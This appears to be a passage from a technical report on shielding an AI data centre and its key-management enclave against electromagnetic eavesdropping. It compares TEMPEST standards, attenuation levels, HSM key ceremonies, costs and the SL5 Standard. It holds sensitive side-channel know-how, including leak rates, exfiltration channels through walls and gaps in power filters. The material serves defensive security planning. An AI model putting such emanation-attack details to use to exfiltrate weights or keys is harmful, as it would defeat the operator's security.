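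The objection is convincing for training methods, hyperparameters and evaluation results, because people have to read and discuss them to do their jobs. In one of RAND's scenarios, a researcher asks a colleague about a training recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing, and the colleague posts all of it in a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. An attacker could then get the recipe through any one of those employees' accounts, however well the operator has shielded the hall.

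It is much weaker for adapters and small models. Nobody can memorise 100 MB of numbers or read them off a screen, so an insider would have to copy the file. The controls that stop people from copying large models can stop this too. A spy might instead ask an employee how the company trained the adapter and then train a similar one. That works if the training data is public or easy to replace, but not if it is private, like a hospital's records.

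Whether a spy needs to attack the hall to get prompts and answers depends partly on how many customers the spy is targeting. A spy targeting one customer can watch that customer's own screens, which are probably easier to reach than a guarded data center. But a spy who wants to search many customers' conversations needs access to the operator's systems. If the operator uses confidential computing, the hall may be the only place that processes all the prompts unencrypted, and even the operator's staff may be unable to read them, in which case bribing an employee would not replace an attack on the hall.

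For the timing of training runs the objection hardly matters, because shielding wouldn't hide the changes in power use anyway.

The objection also gets weaker as an operator makes secrets harder to obtain through its employees. At RAND's highest security level, employees can't work on insights remotely or discuss them outside approved rooms, and may have to live on site. A state that can no longer recruit or overhear these people may find the hall's emissions worth trying to intercept. An operator whose researchers still carry the same secrets on laptops has more urgent security problems to fix.

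### Protect the screens first

Another reason to start with offices is physical. Accelerators never process the document that explains a training method. They run instructions compiled from the code, so someone intercepting their emanations during normal work wouldn't pick up the text. Malicious code would have to find the document on a server and send it out. An office screen displays the text itself, so an eavesdropper can pick it up without malicious code.

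A display cable typically sends the whole picture about 60 times a second. If a page stays on the screen for a minute, an eavesdropper can average 3,600 copies and cut random noise by a factor of 60. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers read phone screens without a line of sight by picking up the signal that the phone sends to its display.

Simpler methods often work too. In tests at 46 companies in 2016, hired testers captured sensitive information just by looking in 91 percent of attempts. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Conversations can also be picked up from a distance. The manufacturer of one directional microphone claims a range of 150 metres, and in a 2014 experiment, researchers recovered speech from high-speed video of objects vibrating in a room, including a bag of crisps.

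RAND's levels follow a similar order. Level 3 calls for clear desks and for windows that don't let outsiders see screens and whiteboards. Level 4 adds radio shielding, along with soundproof rooms, privacy filters and a ban on Wi-Fi wherever people work with insights.

An operator who wants to protect insights should therefore first secure the rooms where researchers discuss methods, the desks where they write code and the consoles from which staff supervise training. Consoles are easy to overlook because they don't store anything valuable, but a dashboard may show a run's size, settings and latest test results. Moving these consoles to a small windowless room far from the perimeter would be a good start, and the operator could add shielding if spying by a state is a realistic threat. Remote access needs the same attention, since an engineer who opens the dashboard at home displays this information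 outside the site's physical protections.

The operator can also reduce what malicious code could find in the hall. Servers can run code without the comments and reports that explain why it works. RAND's level 3 measures also include assembling sensitive software only when a job starts and removing it afterwards. A thief could still steal the compiled program, but would have less time to find it and would have to work out the method from the compiled code.

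## Specifying the protected rooms for modules, ceremonies and checkpoints

The accelerator hall will always hold some secrets that can leak through a faint signal. The key-management enclave needs stronger protection because its keys decrypt every stored checkpoint. Its specification starts with a list of the equipment that must go inside the shield, since anything left outside is unprotected.

### Drawing the boundary

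The HSMs belong inside the protected room, as does the more easily forgotten equipment that handles the same secrets, such as the keypad for entering a PIN.

| Item | When it is red | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| HSM in service | Whenever it uses a key | Inside the shield |
| Key server and re-encryption machine | During every model load | Inside the shield |
| Console, keypad, card reader, printer | When it takes in or shows a secret | Inside the shield |
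| Backup HSM | When someone switches it on | In a safe, and inside the shield when in use |
| Cards that hold shares of a key | While in a reader | In a safe between ceremonies |
| Disks of encrypted checkpoints | Never, if another machine does the encryption | In a locked room |
| Network switch for encrypted traffic | Never | Outside the shield |

Cards and backup HSMs don't radiate without power, so a good safe is enough between uses. But an engineer who tests a backup HSM on a workbench outside the enclave may expose the keys in it. Remote administration creates a similar risk, because the administrator then types the PIN on an office keyboard.

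*TEMPEST-Shielded Facilities*, a chapter of the US Army pamphlet *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and Tempest Protection for Facilities* (1990), advises builders to gather the red equipment in the smallest practical area and put black equipment elsewhere. It adds that some black circuits nearly always remain inside. In the enclave, the HSM's network connection is one such circuit. *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026), a specification from NAVFAC, the US Navy's construction command, recommends converting data lines to optical fibre before they cross the shield. Glass doesn't conduct electrical signals, so the fibre needs no filter.

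### Choosing between 50 and 100 dB

US military practice has two main classes of shielded room, nominally rated at 50 and 100 dB. The difference matters a great deal for a key that stays in use for years, because where noise dominates, an eavesdropper must record for 100,000 times as long to overcome 50 dB of shielding.

| Recording time without a shield | Behind 50 dB | Behind 100 dB |
|---|---|---|
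| 1 second | 28 hours | 317 years |
| 1 minute | 69 days | 19,000 years |
| 1 hour | 11 years | 1.1 million years |

Nobody has published the first column for a modern HSM, so the designer has to guess. If an unshielded attack would take minutes, a 50 dB room might protect a key that changes every month but not a root key that lasts for years.

Assuming malicious code inside the enclave leads to a similar answer. To keep a key safe for a year, leakage must be limited to one bit every 34 hours, which takes about 86 dB more attenuation than the hall's target of 3 kbit/s. The enclave might have ten machines instead of 10,000, which lowers the requirement by 30 dB, so it needs roughly 56 dB more than the hall if its machines can transmit as strongly as the hall's.

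The rooms that hold root and wrapping keys should therefore have 100 dB of shielding. An operator who controls the land within 100 metres of them could use less, because moving the nearest listener from 10 to 100 metres away weakens the signal by about 20 dB.

The two classes differ mainly in how builders close the joints and openings. The 1990 figures below come from the Army pamphlet, and the 2026 figures for the 50 dB room come from NAVFAC's *TEMPEST Demountable Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), which covers bolted rooms under 50 square metres.

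| Part | 50 dB room | 100 dB room |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | Clamped panels, thin steel sheet or metal foil | Continuously welded steel, about 3.4 mm thick |
| Entrance | Vestibule with two shielded doors | The same, with an interlock and alarm |
| Pipe joints at the wall | Compression fittings or threads | Welds all the way round |
| Power filters | 50 dB from 14 kHz (1990), 100 dB by default (2026) | 100 dB from 14 kHz to 1 GHz |
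| Expected life | "Many years" (1990), "short service life" (2026) | Long, with maintenance |

The disagreement about the life of a 50 dB room is probably smaller than it looks. *TEMPEST-Shielded Facilities* describes factory-made rooms that start at about 100 dB. They may soon drop below that, but should stay above 50 dB for many years if staff maintain them, though the pamphlet says there is little data. NAVFAC asks for only 60 dB against radio waves in its bolted rooms, which leaves a margin of only 10 dB. The pamphlet recommends specifying the maker's full advertised attenuation even where 50 dB would do, because the extra margin adds little to the price.

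Foil is the cheapest material and the easiest to damage, since a nail or screw goes straight through it. *TEMPEST-Shielded Facilities* found no well-documented evidence for vendors' claims that foil lasts, so a permanent enclave should use steel.

### Pipes, doors and filters

A pipe or air duct would let radio waves out of the room, so builders replace the opening with a metal tube too narrow for the waves to travel along. Below a certain frequency, called the cutoff, a wave dies away inside the tube. For a tube with a square cross-section:

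> cutoff frequency = speed of light ÷ (2 × width)
>
> attenuation in dB ≈ 27.3 × (length ÷ width) × √(1 − (frequency ÷ cutoff)²)

For protection up to 1 GHz, the Army pamphlet allows a tube up to 10.2 cm wide. A tube of that width has a cutoff frequency of 1.47 GHz, and a 1 GHz signal loses 20 dB over each 10.2 cm of its length. The loss is 60 dB if the tube is three times as long as it is wide, and 100 dB if it is five times as long as it is wide. The pamphlet accepts a length-to-width ratio of 3:1 for a 50 dB room, but NAVFAC now requires 5:1.

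The same tube offers almost no protection against the 2,565 MHz clock signal that Horvath and colleagues picked up from a graphics card, because that signal is above the cutoff. For protection up to 10 GHz, each opening can be at most 1 cm wide, so air vents use a honeycomb of narrow metal cells. NAVFAC lists three cell widths and three panel depths. If these are paired in the order listed, each cell is only four times as deep as it is wide. That doesn't meet the specification's own 5:1 rule, so the designer should choose a deeper panel.

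A tube also stops working if a wire runs through it, because the wire carries the signal out. An optical fibre cable with a steel strengthening wire can cause the same problem. Metal pipes can carry stray currents away from the shield, so NAVFAC requires each pipe to have a non-conducting section at least 15 cm long, within 5 cm of the outside of the wall.

Doors wear out before the rest of the shielding. Most seal with rows of springy metal fingers, which lose contact as they bend or get dirty. NAVFAC's welded-room specification requires a door design that has survived 100,000 openings, or five and a half years at 50 a day. The specification for bolted rooms is inconsistent, because its notes warn against doors tested to fewer than 50,000 cycles but its test clause requires only 5,000. A contractor could meet that clause with a door that wears out in months.

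The vestibule's interlock stops people from opening both doors at once. It unlocks during a power failure so that nobody gets trapped, but the shield can then fail too. The HSMs should stop using keys whenever the alarm for two open doors sounds.

The frequency range matters as much as the attenuation. By default, the 100 dB specification only covers frequencies up to 1 GHz, because it is mainly meant to protect equipment from the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. An operator who copies it unchanged gets no guarantee of shielding at the clock frequencies of modern processors. The bolted-room specification requires less attenuation but covers frequencies up to 18 GHz. A good contract for the enclave would require 100 dB up to at least 10 GHz.

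Most power filters start working at 14 kHz, so lower-frequency signals that could still carry a key pass through. Some filters are also weaker in use than their data sheets suggest, because the usual test under load covers only 100 kHz to 20 MHz. NAVFAC explains that the heavier "X" series also meets its rating below 100 kHz. The safest measure against the lowest-frequency signals is to disconnect the mains and run the key ceremony on batteries.

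WBDG (2026), a library of US government building standards, lists a new specification for the radio shielding of fixed facilities. A designer should check it before copying clauses from either of the other two.

### Three documents that people confuse

Vendors and consultants often call a product or room "TEMPEST compliant" without saying which document they mean. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in the trade magazine *In Compliance*, describes growing confusion about the requirements for secure rooms. Three US documents cover equipment, installation and walls.

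The first is TEMPEST/1-92, *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), from NSTISS, the US committee on the security of government systems. The second is TEMPEST/2-95, *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), from the same committee. The third is NSA 94-106, the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994).

| Document | What it covers | Question it answers for the enclave |
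|---|---|---|
| TEMPEST/1-92 | Laboratory tests of single devices | How strongly does this console or HSM radiate? |
| TEMPEST/2-95 | Placing red and black equipment and wiring | How far must this cable be from that machine? |
| NSA 94-106 | Building and testing shielded rooms | How much does the finished room weaken a signal? |

Meeting the requirements for equipment, room shielding or installation does not establish that the other two are met. A certified console can still leak through a telephone line beside it, and a room that meets its shielding requirements can still contain a badly placed cable.

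TEMPEST/2-95 classifies equipment by its laboratory results and sites by their inspectable space, the area where the operator could find and remove a listening device or where interception isn't practical. It warns of possible hazards from ordinary commercial equipment, including any HSM without a TEMPEST test, unless the site has more than 100 metres of inspectable space. If the space is under 20 metres, even equipment that meets the strictest limits should be 50 cm from black equipment, black power lines and outgoing cables. US military projects now use a later document, TEMPEST/1-13, which Ignyte's *Traditional Security Checklist* dates to January 2014.

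A private operator can't make full use of the first document. The 1992 original is marked confidential, and NSA's *Certified TEMPEST Products List (CTPL) Level I* describes certified products as intended for government bodies and their contractors. The enclave therefore has to rely more on its walls.

NSA 94-106 is easier to apply because its text is public. It requires power filters to provide 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz and the room to keep its attenuation for five years without anyone retightening the bolts. Testers measure around every door frame, duct and filter, and at least once for every 17 square metres of surface. The lowest reading becomes the rating of the whole room. The radio tests skip the frequencies between 1 GHz and 10 GHz, so the operator should add tests at its own equipment's clock frequencies. NAVFAC's reference list wrongly dates the document to 1964, the date of its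 predecessor.

### The HSM room and the limits of FIPS 140-3

Buyers usually judge an HSM by its certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. The standard has four levels and covers matters such as who may use the device and how it responds to tampering. At level 3, which is typical for HSMs, the device must erase its unprotected keys if someone opens it.

FIPS 140-3 has a section on non-invasive attacks, which use signals such as power consumption or radio emissions without opening the device. At levels 1 and 2, the maker only has to document any protection it claims. At levels 3 and 4, the device is supposed to pass tests that NIST has approved, but NIST's list of approved tests, SP 800-140F, was empty when it was published in 2020. Certificates since then have commonly marked the section "N/A".

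A level 3 certificate is therefore good evidence that an HSM resists tampering, but not that it resists eavesdropping. The older FIPS 140-2 required modules to meet ordinary limits on radio interference, but those limits exist to protect radio reception, and FIPS 140-3 dropped the requirement. The operator should check whether NIST has approved any tests since, and ask the maker for its own side-channel results.

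The operator can also give an eavesdropper fewer operations to record. In the earlier example of a hall with 156 copies of a model, each reloaded once a week, the HSM would use its wrapping key about 8,100 times a year if each load required a separate request. It would use the root key just as often if it recovered the wrapping key every time, but only a few times a year if the wrapping key stayed inside the HSM between loads. The HSM should refuse requests beyond the planned number, because an attacker on the network could otherwise trigger thousands of operations for a listener outside to record.

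The root key is safest in a separate HSM that stays switched off in a safe. Operators of the internet's naming system protect their most important key this way.

### A key ceremony, step by step

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Verifying its digitally signed parts ultimately depends on a single root key. ICANN, which coordinates the system, uses this key in ceremonies about four times a year at two sites, in California and Virginia. It publishes the scripts and streams the ceremonies online.

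A routine ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. The participants sign in, and two safe controllers open separate safes for the equipment and the access cards. They hide the combinations from the camera.
2. The administrator reads out the serial numbers of the HSM and its tamper-evident bags, and witnesses compare them with the records of the last ceremony.
3. The administrator starts a laptop that has no hard disk or battery.
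4. At least three of seven trusted volunteers hand over their cards, which activate the HSM.
5. The administrator loads a file of public keys that need signatures. A representative of the company that prepared it reads out a short fingerprint of the file, so that everyone can check that it is the right one.
6. The HSM signs the keys. The administrator switches it off, and the equipment goes back into new sealed bags and the safes.

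Almost everything said aloud or shown on a screen in this ceremony is public. An AI operator can copy the script and the division of roles, but its own ceremonies may involve secrets at several of the same steps.

| Moment | Secret that could leak | Precaution in the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the safe | Combination, by sight | Keep cameras away from the dial |
| Checking serial numbers | None | Participants may read them aloud |
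| Activating the HSM | PIN, through a keyboard or by sight | Use a keypad wired directly to the HSM |
| Comparing fingerprints | None for a large file, but a short password is easy to guess from its fingerprint | Never make a fingerprint of a password |
| Using the key | The key itself, by radio or power line | Close both doors and run on batteries |
| Making a backup | Shares of the key, on a screen or printer | Write the shares directly to cards |

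For years, ICANN's public scripts printed the PIN that participants had to type, so an eavesdropper who recorded every keystroke would have learned nothing new. The protection came from the cards and the safes. An AI operator could likewise design the ceremony so that nobody types or speaks anything secret.

Where people must discuss secrets, the metal walls may not be enough, because radio shielding isn't designed to block sound. NAVFAC rates walls by sound transmission class, a standard measure of how well they block sound, and notes that TEMPEST rooms may need 45 or more instead of the minimum of 30. Loudspeakers are also a risk because they can act as microphones. NAVFAC's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), a guide to rooms for highly classified work, suggests an amplifier inside the room that lets sound signals travel only towards the speakers. The same applies to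 fire alarms with voice announcements.

Streaming key ceremonies live, as ICANN does, would be a mistake here. Witnesses still need a record, but the cameras should store the recording inside the enclave, and someone should check it for visible PINs before it leaves.

### Does the vault need the same shield?

The split as usually described gives the checkpoint vault full shielding. This is inconsistent, because a stored model has as many bits as the same model in the hall. If the model's size protects it in the hall, the same is true in the vault.

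The vault may need less protection. Its disks hold encrypted checkpoints, so they are black equipment, and a disk on a shelf doesn't radiate. Someone who managed to record emanations from the disks would very slowly collect only ciphertext.

The machine that decrypts checkpoints and re-encrypts them for the hall is an ordinary server that holds the data key, and it may lack the HSM's defences against side channels. It performs 62.5 billion AES operations with that key each time it reads a 1 TB checkpoint, or about 3.3 trillion a year at one load a week. No other machine in the enclave gives an eavesdropper so many chances to observe a long-lived secret in use.

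The re-encryption machine therefore needs 100 dB shielding, and the disks can go in a locked and guarded room next door. With separate rooms, an intruder who gets into one shouldn't find both the key and the ciphertext, and maintenance staff don't have to open the shielded door every time a disk fails.

Shielding the whole vault can still be reasonable. Software may write unencrypted temporary files to a disk by mistake, and the controllers of self-encrypting disks handle both keys and unencrypted weights. Unless the operator can rule out both problems, the disks are red and belong inside the shield. For a small vault, one larger shielded room may also be simpler to build than two rooms with a filtered connection between them. The specification should state which of these reasons applies, because otherwise a reviewer could fairly ask why the hall doesn't get the same shield.

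### Who accredits a private site

In US government projects, a certified TEMPEST technical authority reviews the design and recommends countermeasures, and an accrediting official must approve expensive ones such as shields and filters. The review can save money because, according to NAVFAC's guide to classified rooms, sites on domestic US military bases normally need only red and black separation. Sites that are off base or share a wall with a non-government neighbour may need more.

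A private AI laboratory can't hire such an authority, because NSTISS defines the role as a US government employee appointed by a department or agency. The accrediting official also works within the government's system for classified information. If part of the site does classified work, the sponsoring agency can accredit that part. Otherwise, no public body appears to accredit a private key-management room against emanations, so the operator must arrange its own approval.

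For US defence procurement, *Compromising emanations* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the agency that needs protected equipment to state the standard, the markings, the acceptance tests and the date until which the accreditation is valid. An AI operator can set the same four things for its rooms. The person who signs off should not report to the manager responsible for the construction budget. An independent laboratory should take the measurements, as NAVFAC requires for acceptance tests, and a former government specialist could review the design before anyone orders steel.

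A yearly retest would be sensible, with another after any change to a door, filter or cable entry. The test reports also need protection. NAVFAC warns designers that combining a room's location with its required attenuation may make the specification classified. At a private site, an attacker could use the same information to work out how good a receiver to bring.

### Common failures

Many failures happen after the builders leave, when someone makes a small change that seems to have nothing to do with the shield.

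| Failure | What happens | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| A technician runs a black cable beside a red one | The red signal passes onto the black cable and leaves the room | Keep them 50 cm apart and inspect after every change |
| Staff export a key because the HSM is slow or awkward | A copy ends up on a server without shielding | Set the key as non-exportable when the HSM creates it |
| An installer uses fibre with a metal core or armour | The metal carries signals through the wall | Order fibre without metal and check the cut end |
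| Someone fixes a shelf to a shielded wall | A screw makes a hole in the shield | Build a separate inner wall for fittings |
| The builder tests only the empty room | Nobody measures the leaks from later work | Test when the shield is closed and again when everything is in place |
| A filter works in the laboratory but not with the real load | Signals escape along the power line | Specify and test it over the loads the room will actually have |

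Exporting a key is the worst of these failures because it bypasses the shield completely, while the others weaken it. It is also the hardest to detect from outside, since the room will still pass every radio test.

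## Choosing the hall's protection and comparing the costs

The key-management enclave follows the US Army's rule of shielding only the smallest practical space, which also saves money. *TEMPEST-Shielded Facilities* says that a shield's cost is roughly proportional to its surface area. A small room also needs fewer filters and pipe fittings, and makes it easier to keep red and black cables apart.

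The pamphlet allows an exception when a large part of a building needs protection, a case it treats as unusual. An AI data center is such a case, because the accelerator hall can fill most of the building and nearly all its equipment handles unencrypted weights. For spaces this large, the pamphlet recommends building the shield into the structure, with steel sheets in the floor and metal foil in the walls and ceiling. The rule therefore doesn't settle whether to leave the hall unshielded, so the operator has to compare the costs.

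### What the shield costs

Suppose the enclave is a room 10 metres long, 9 metres wide and 3 metres high, and the hall measures 200 by 100 by 8 metres. The hall has about 220 times the floor area of the room but only 152 times the surface area.

The pamphlet gives 1985 prices for 50 dB shields. Factory-made rooms of up to 93 square metres cost about $28 per square foot of shield, including doors, and larger custom rooms cost up to 40 percent more. A large shield of foil or thin sheet metal cost about $20 per square foot, without doors or interior finish. US prices have roughly tripled since then, so the figures in the table are three times these.

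| | Enclave, factory-made room | Hall, foil or thin sheet | Hall, custom panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface area | 294 m² (3,165 sq ft) | 44,800 m² (482,000 sq ft) | 44,800 m² (482,000 sq ft) |
| 1985 price per square foot | $28 | $20 | $39 |
| Total in 1985 | $89,000 | $9.6 million | $19 million |
| Total today, roughly | $270,000 | $29 million | $57 million |

The welded steel room that root keys need would cost more than $270,000, but it is so small that even several times that amount would hardly matter. The hall's figures are less certain, because shielding costs may not have risen at the same rate as other prices. Vendors' quotes can also be deceptive, according to the pamphlet. In 1985, a shielding contractor might have quoted $6 per square foot, less than a third of the full price, if someone else was building the rest of the wall.

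The equipment inside the hall costs far more than the shield. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study by MIRI, a US nonprofit that works on risks from AI, assumes $4 million for a rack of 72 accelerators. If each rack takes up 20 square metres, including aisles and cooling equipment, the hall has room for 1,000 racks worth $4 billion in total. A foil shield would add 0.7 percent to that, and custom panels 1.4 percent. Even if the true price is twice as high, the shield would add less than 3 percent to the cost of the equipment, so price alone is a weak reason to leave the hall unshielded.

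### Power, delay and upkeep

Bringing power through the shield is harder than building the walls. Mitchell (2026), in *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds*, reports that Nvidia's latest open design supports racks of up to 250 kW and includes a liquid-cooled busbar (a heavy metal conductor) that carries 5,000 amperes. At that power, 1,000 racks would draw 250 MW. Delivering 250 kW takes 5,000 amperes at 50 volts, but only about 300 amperes at 480 volts three-phase. The filters therefore belong on the higher-voltage side, and the equipment that lowers the voltage belongs inside the shield.

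MIRI expects power filters to be the main expense in shielding a group of racks, but found it hard to estimate their price in mass production because manufacturers mostly make them by hand, to order.

Gabrielson's older guide, *Assessing the Need for Shielding at Secure Data Processing Facilities*, recommends isolation transformers as an alternative for large loads and says they are sometimes enough without filters. These transformers transfer power magnetically between two separate windings, but high frequencies can still cross from one winding to the other, so the protection is incomplete.

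Gabrielson also describes a US rule of the time that waived power-line filters for domestic sites with an average load above 100 kVA. A single 250 kW rack exceeds that threshold, but an AI operator shouldn't rely on the waiver, because malicious code can make thousands of machines transmit at the same time.

Filters also have to let the 50 or 60 Hz supply through, and MIRI notes that commercial TEMPEST filters typically leave a band of several kHz open. If that band is 10 kHz wide and the signal is as strong as the noise, Shannon's formula allows 10 kbit/s on each cable, while the limit for the whole hall is about 3 kbit/s. A filter that starts at 1 kHz would allow 1 kbit/s per cable, which is still too much for a hall with many feeds. The operator would also have to smooth the load with batteries or add noise to the line. MIRI estimates that added noise could reduce the capacity to tens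 of bits per second per cable, but recommends building and attacking a prototype before trusting its design.

Delay could cost more than the shield and the filters together. If the equipment is useful for five years, a $4 billion hall loses about $2.2 million in value each day it stands idle. Two weeks of delay would cost about as much as the foil shield, and three months about $200 million. An operator who plans the shield from the start may avoid most of this delay by installing it while waiting for power or chips. Adding the shield later would probably mean emptying the hall, because part of it goes under the floor.

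Upkeep grows with the shield's surface area. NSA 94-106 calls for at least one measurement for every 17 square metres, or 18 for the example room and about 2,640 for the hall. At 15 minutes each, testing the hall would take about 660 hours. The lowest reading sets the rating of the whole shield, so a larger shield has more chances to fail. Gabrielson adds that steel rooms tend to loosen with age and need periodic repair.

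Whole-hall shielding is therefore expensive mainly when it delays the hall or has to be added later. For a new building, the largest unknown is the power supply.

### Four designs compared

The operator can choose among four designs, each of which includes a fully shielded enclave.

| Design | Secrets it covers | What drives the cost | What must be true for it to suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave only | Root, wrapping and data keys | One or two small steel rooms | The hall stays under 3 kbit/s with ordinary walls, and no long-lived data key enters it |
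| Enclave, with distance and basic hygiene in the hall | The same keys, and large models if the distance is great enough | Land, guards and radio surveys | Nobody can place a receiver on the land or tap a cable, and malicious code reaches only a few machines |
| Enclave and shielded racks | The same keys, and large models on the shielded racks | Doors, filters and pipe fittings for every enclosure | Every machine that holds protected weights is in a shielded rack, and staff keep the doors closed |
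| Enclave and shielded hall | The same keys, all large models, and smaller secrets if the attenuation is high enough | Power filters, delay and testing | The shield keeps its rating, and the operator controls slow signals on the power line |

None of the designs hides the timing of training runs unless the operator also smooths the load.

Building only the enclave is hard to justify if the attacker may be a state. MIRI cites a 2020 experiment called BitJabber, in which software used ordinary memory chips to send 100 kbit/s by radio through a 15 cm concrete wall. At that speed, one machine could send a trillion-weight model, compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, in 133 days. The attacker would need a receiver close to the wall, which an operator who shares a building with other companies can't rule out. Guarded land around the hall could keep a receiver away, but it is already part of the second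 design.

The basic hygiene in the second design costs little. The operator separates red and black wiring, uses optical fibre for data cables leaving the hall, covers indicator lamps visible from outside, and removes display cables, loudspeakers and wireless devices that the servers don't need. The operator also carries out regular radio surveys. According to NSTISS, TEMPEST security depends on how people install equipment as well as on the equipment and the building, so hygiene is worthwhile in all four designs.

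### How much shielding distance can replace

Gabrielson describes a way to estimate how much shielding a site needs. The engineer starts with the strongest signals in the equipment's radio-interference test report, assumes they all carry secrets, and subtracts the loss over the distance to the nearest possible listener. If the result is still above the permitted level, the operator adds enough distance or shielding to make up the difference.

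An AI hall requires two changes. The engineer starts from a test server running deliberately noisy code instead of an interference report, and takes the permitted level from the hall's leakage target, because the full TEMPEST limits are classified:

> attenuation needed = one server's signal relative to the noise at 10 m + 10 × log₁₀(number of servers) − highest tolerable signal-to-noise ratio − loss from extra distance

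All four quantities are in decibels. Suppose one server's signal is as strong as the noise at 10 metres in a band 100 kHz wide, so the first term is 0 dB. This assumption would allow at most 1.9 kbit/s at 87.5 metres, where Sun and colleagues achieved about 1.2 kbit/s outdoors. If the 1,000 racks hold 20 servers each, the 20,000 servers add 43 dB. Keeping the hall under 3 kbit/s requires a total signal 17 dB below the noise. The walls therefore have to provide 60 dB of attenuation if the listener can get within 10 metres.

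| Nearest place for a receiver | Loss compared with 10 m | Attenuation the walls must provide | Land the operator must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 dB | 60 dB | 3 hectares |
| 100 m | 20 dB | 40 dB | 11 hectares |
| 300 m | 30 dB | 30 dB | 48 hectares |
| 1 km | 40 dB | 20 dB | 376 hectares |

A directional antenna could give the attacker another 20 dB, which would raise every figure in the third column by the same amount. A 50 dB shield would then be enough only if the operator controlled about 300 metres in every direction.

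Without a shield, ordinary walls would have to provide 20 to 40 dB of attenuation even at a distance of one kilometre. Gabrielson reports that a single layer of dry brick provides almost none below 300 MHz and usually less than 5 dB above that, and that blocks and plain concrete perform nearly the same. Reinforced concrete does better, but Gabrielson warns against expecting much from it above 30 MHz. Metal cladding may help if the builder joins the panels well. The operator should measure the finished building's attenuation before relying on it.

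The result depends heavily on how many servers the attacker controls. If the malicious code runs in only one rack of 20 servers, each figure in the third column falls by 30 dB. A distance of about 300 metres or more would then be enough protection against an ordinary antenna, without shielding. Strict control over which code may run can therefore replace some of the shielding, as long as that control works.

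Distance is cheapest on a rural site where the operator needs the land anyway. It gives no protection against a receiver that a visitor leaves inside the fence, and little against signals on a cable or pipe. Gabrielson points out that a building's power wiring can act as a very large antenna and radiate a signal it has picked up indoors. In rented buildings, operators often can't choose their neighbors. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that companies handling frontier AI should at least know who their neighbors are, and warns against choosing a site in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur on price alone.

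Small secrets need much more attenuation. Protecting a 100 MB adapter for a year takes about 21 dB more than meeting the 3 kbit/s target, or 81 dB in total at 10 metres with an ordinary antenna. A 50 dB shield with 300 metres of controlled land comes within 1 dB of that. Protecting a 50 kB description of a training method would take 114 dB, which a hall can realistically provide only with both 100 dB walls and a large site.

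### Shielded racks or a shielded hall

Shielding racks instead of the hall seems to follow the Army's rule more closely. MIRI's example uses 68 square metres of metal panels to enclose a pod of eight racks. The 125 pods in the hall would need 8,500 square metres, less than a fifth of the hall's surface. MIRI estimates that each enclosure, with its filters and monitoring equipment, would cost between $35,000 and $150,000. Enclosing every pod would therefore cost $4 million to $19 million, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the equipment's price.

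These figures come from a three-week survey and assume mass production. They are also for lighter protection with a different purpose. MIRI wanted to help inspectors enforce an international agreement on AI, so its design combines cheap enclosures with radio jamming, sensors and unannounced inspections. The design allows each enclosure to leak a few kbit/s. If each of the 125 pods leaked 3 kbit/s and an attacker could separate their signals, the hall would leak a total of 375 kbit/s.

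According to MIRI, tests suggest that some existing enclosures are stronger, reaching 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. That is hard to achieve for an AI rack, which needs openings for large power cables, cooling air and many optical fibres. Liquid cooling reduces the need for air but adds pipes. Shielding 1,000 racks separately requires at least 1,000 doors and 1,000 sets of filters, so the smaller surface doesn't guarantee a lower price.

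Repairs are another problem for shielded racks. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. To repair hardware inside a shielded rack, technicians have to open its door, and the rack loses its protection until they close it, so the operator would have to stop all protected work in the rack before each repair. In a shielded hall, technicians work inside the shield and can open a rack without weakening the shield.

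Shielded racks therefore make most sense when only a few racks hold the protected models. The break-even number of racks is the price of shielding the hall divided by the price of shielding one rack. If a high-grade rack enclosure cost $100,000, which is only a guess, 290 of them would cost as much as a foil shield for the hall. The operator can also put 20 dB rack enclosures inside a 50 dB hall, which gives up to 70 dB without making either shield especially difficult to build.

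For an operator concerned about the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, a shielded hall could also protect against that, though the power lines would need surge protection as well. Pulse protection works best when it encloses as much essential equipment as possible, which is the opposite of the TEMPEST rule.

Radio shielding does little to stop hardware that an attacker has hidden inside the facility from sending data by means other than radio. MIRI cites a 2013 experiment that used ultrasound to send 17 Mbit/s through 63.5 mm of steel. The researchers had to attach a device to each side of the metal, so the attack requires access to both sides of a wall. Inspections and guards are the main defense against such attacks in every design.

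### What the SL5 Standard requires

The SL5 Standard calls for more protection than any of the three cheaper designs. It divides facilities into Red Zones, where people or machines may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning for every Red Zone, and ban wireless equipment and ordinary windows. They also want Weight Enclave systems that process protected models to be housed in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106. Since the accelerator hall is a Red Zone, an operator following the standard would need both a shielded perimeter and shielded racks.

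The draft does leave operators some choice, because its building requirements call for only a suitable subset of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that handle their most sensitive information. The subset depends on whether the operator mainly wants to prevent the theft of weights and keys, or also wants to guard against sabotage, the theft of algorithms and threats from the AI systems themselves. An operator concerned only with weights and keys might argue that the split satisfies a suitable subset. But the draft doesn't specify which requirements such an operator may drop, and its emanation control applies to Red Zones without an exception for large halls. An operator who builds only the enclave therefore can't reasonably claim to meet the standard.

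The standard is also hard to turn into a building specification. It cites TEMPEST/1-92 for shielding Red Zones, but that document covers equipment, not walls. Its citation of NSA 94-106 for racks is more useful, although that document was written for rooms, and a rack drawing hundreds of kilowatts is harder to shield.

The standard is still at version 0.1, which the SL5 Task Force (2026) last updated on June 4. SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists several that affect the choice between designs:

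- which TEMPEST zone class Red Zones should have
- whether shielded racks need the full attenuation in NSA 94-106 or less
- whether Weight Enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings
- how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share

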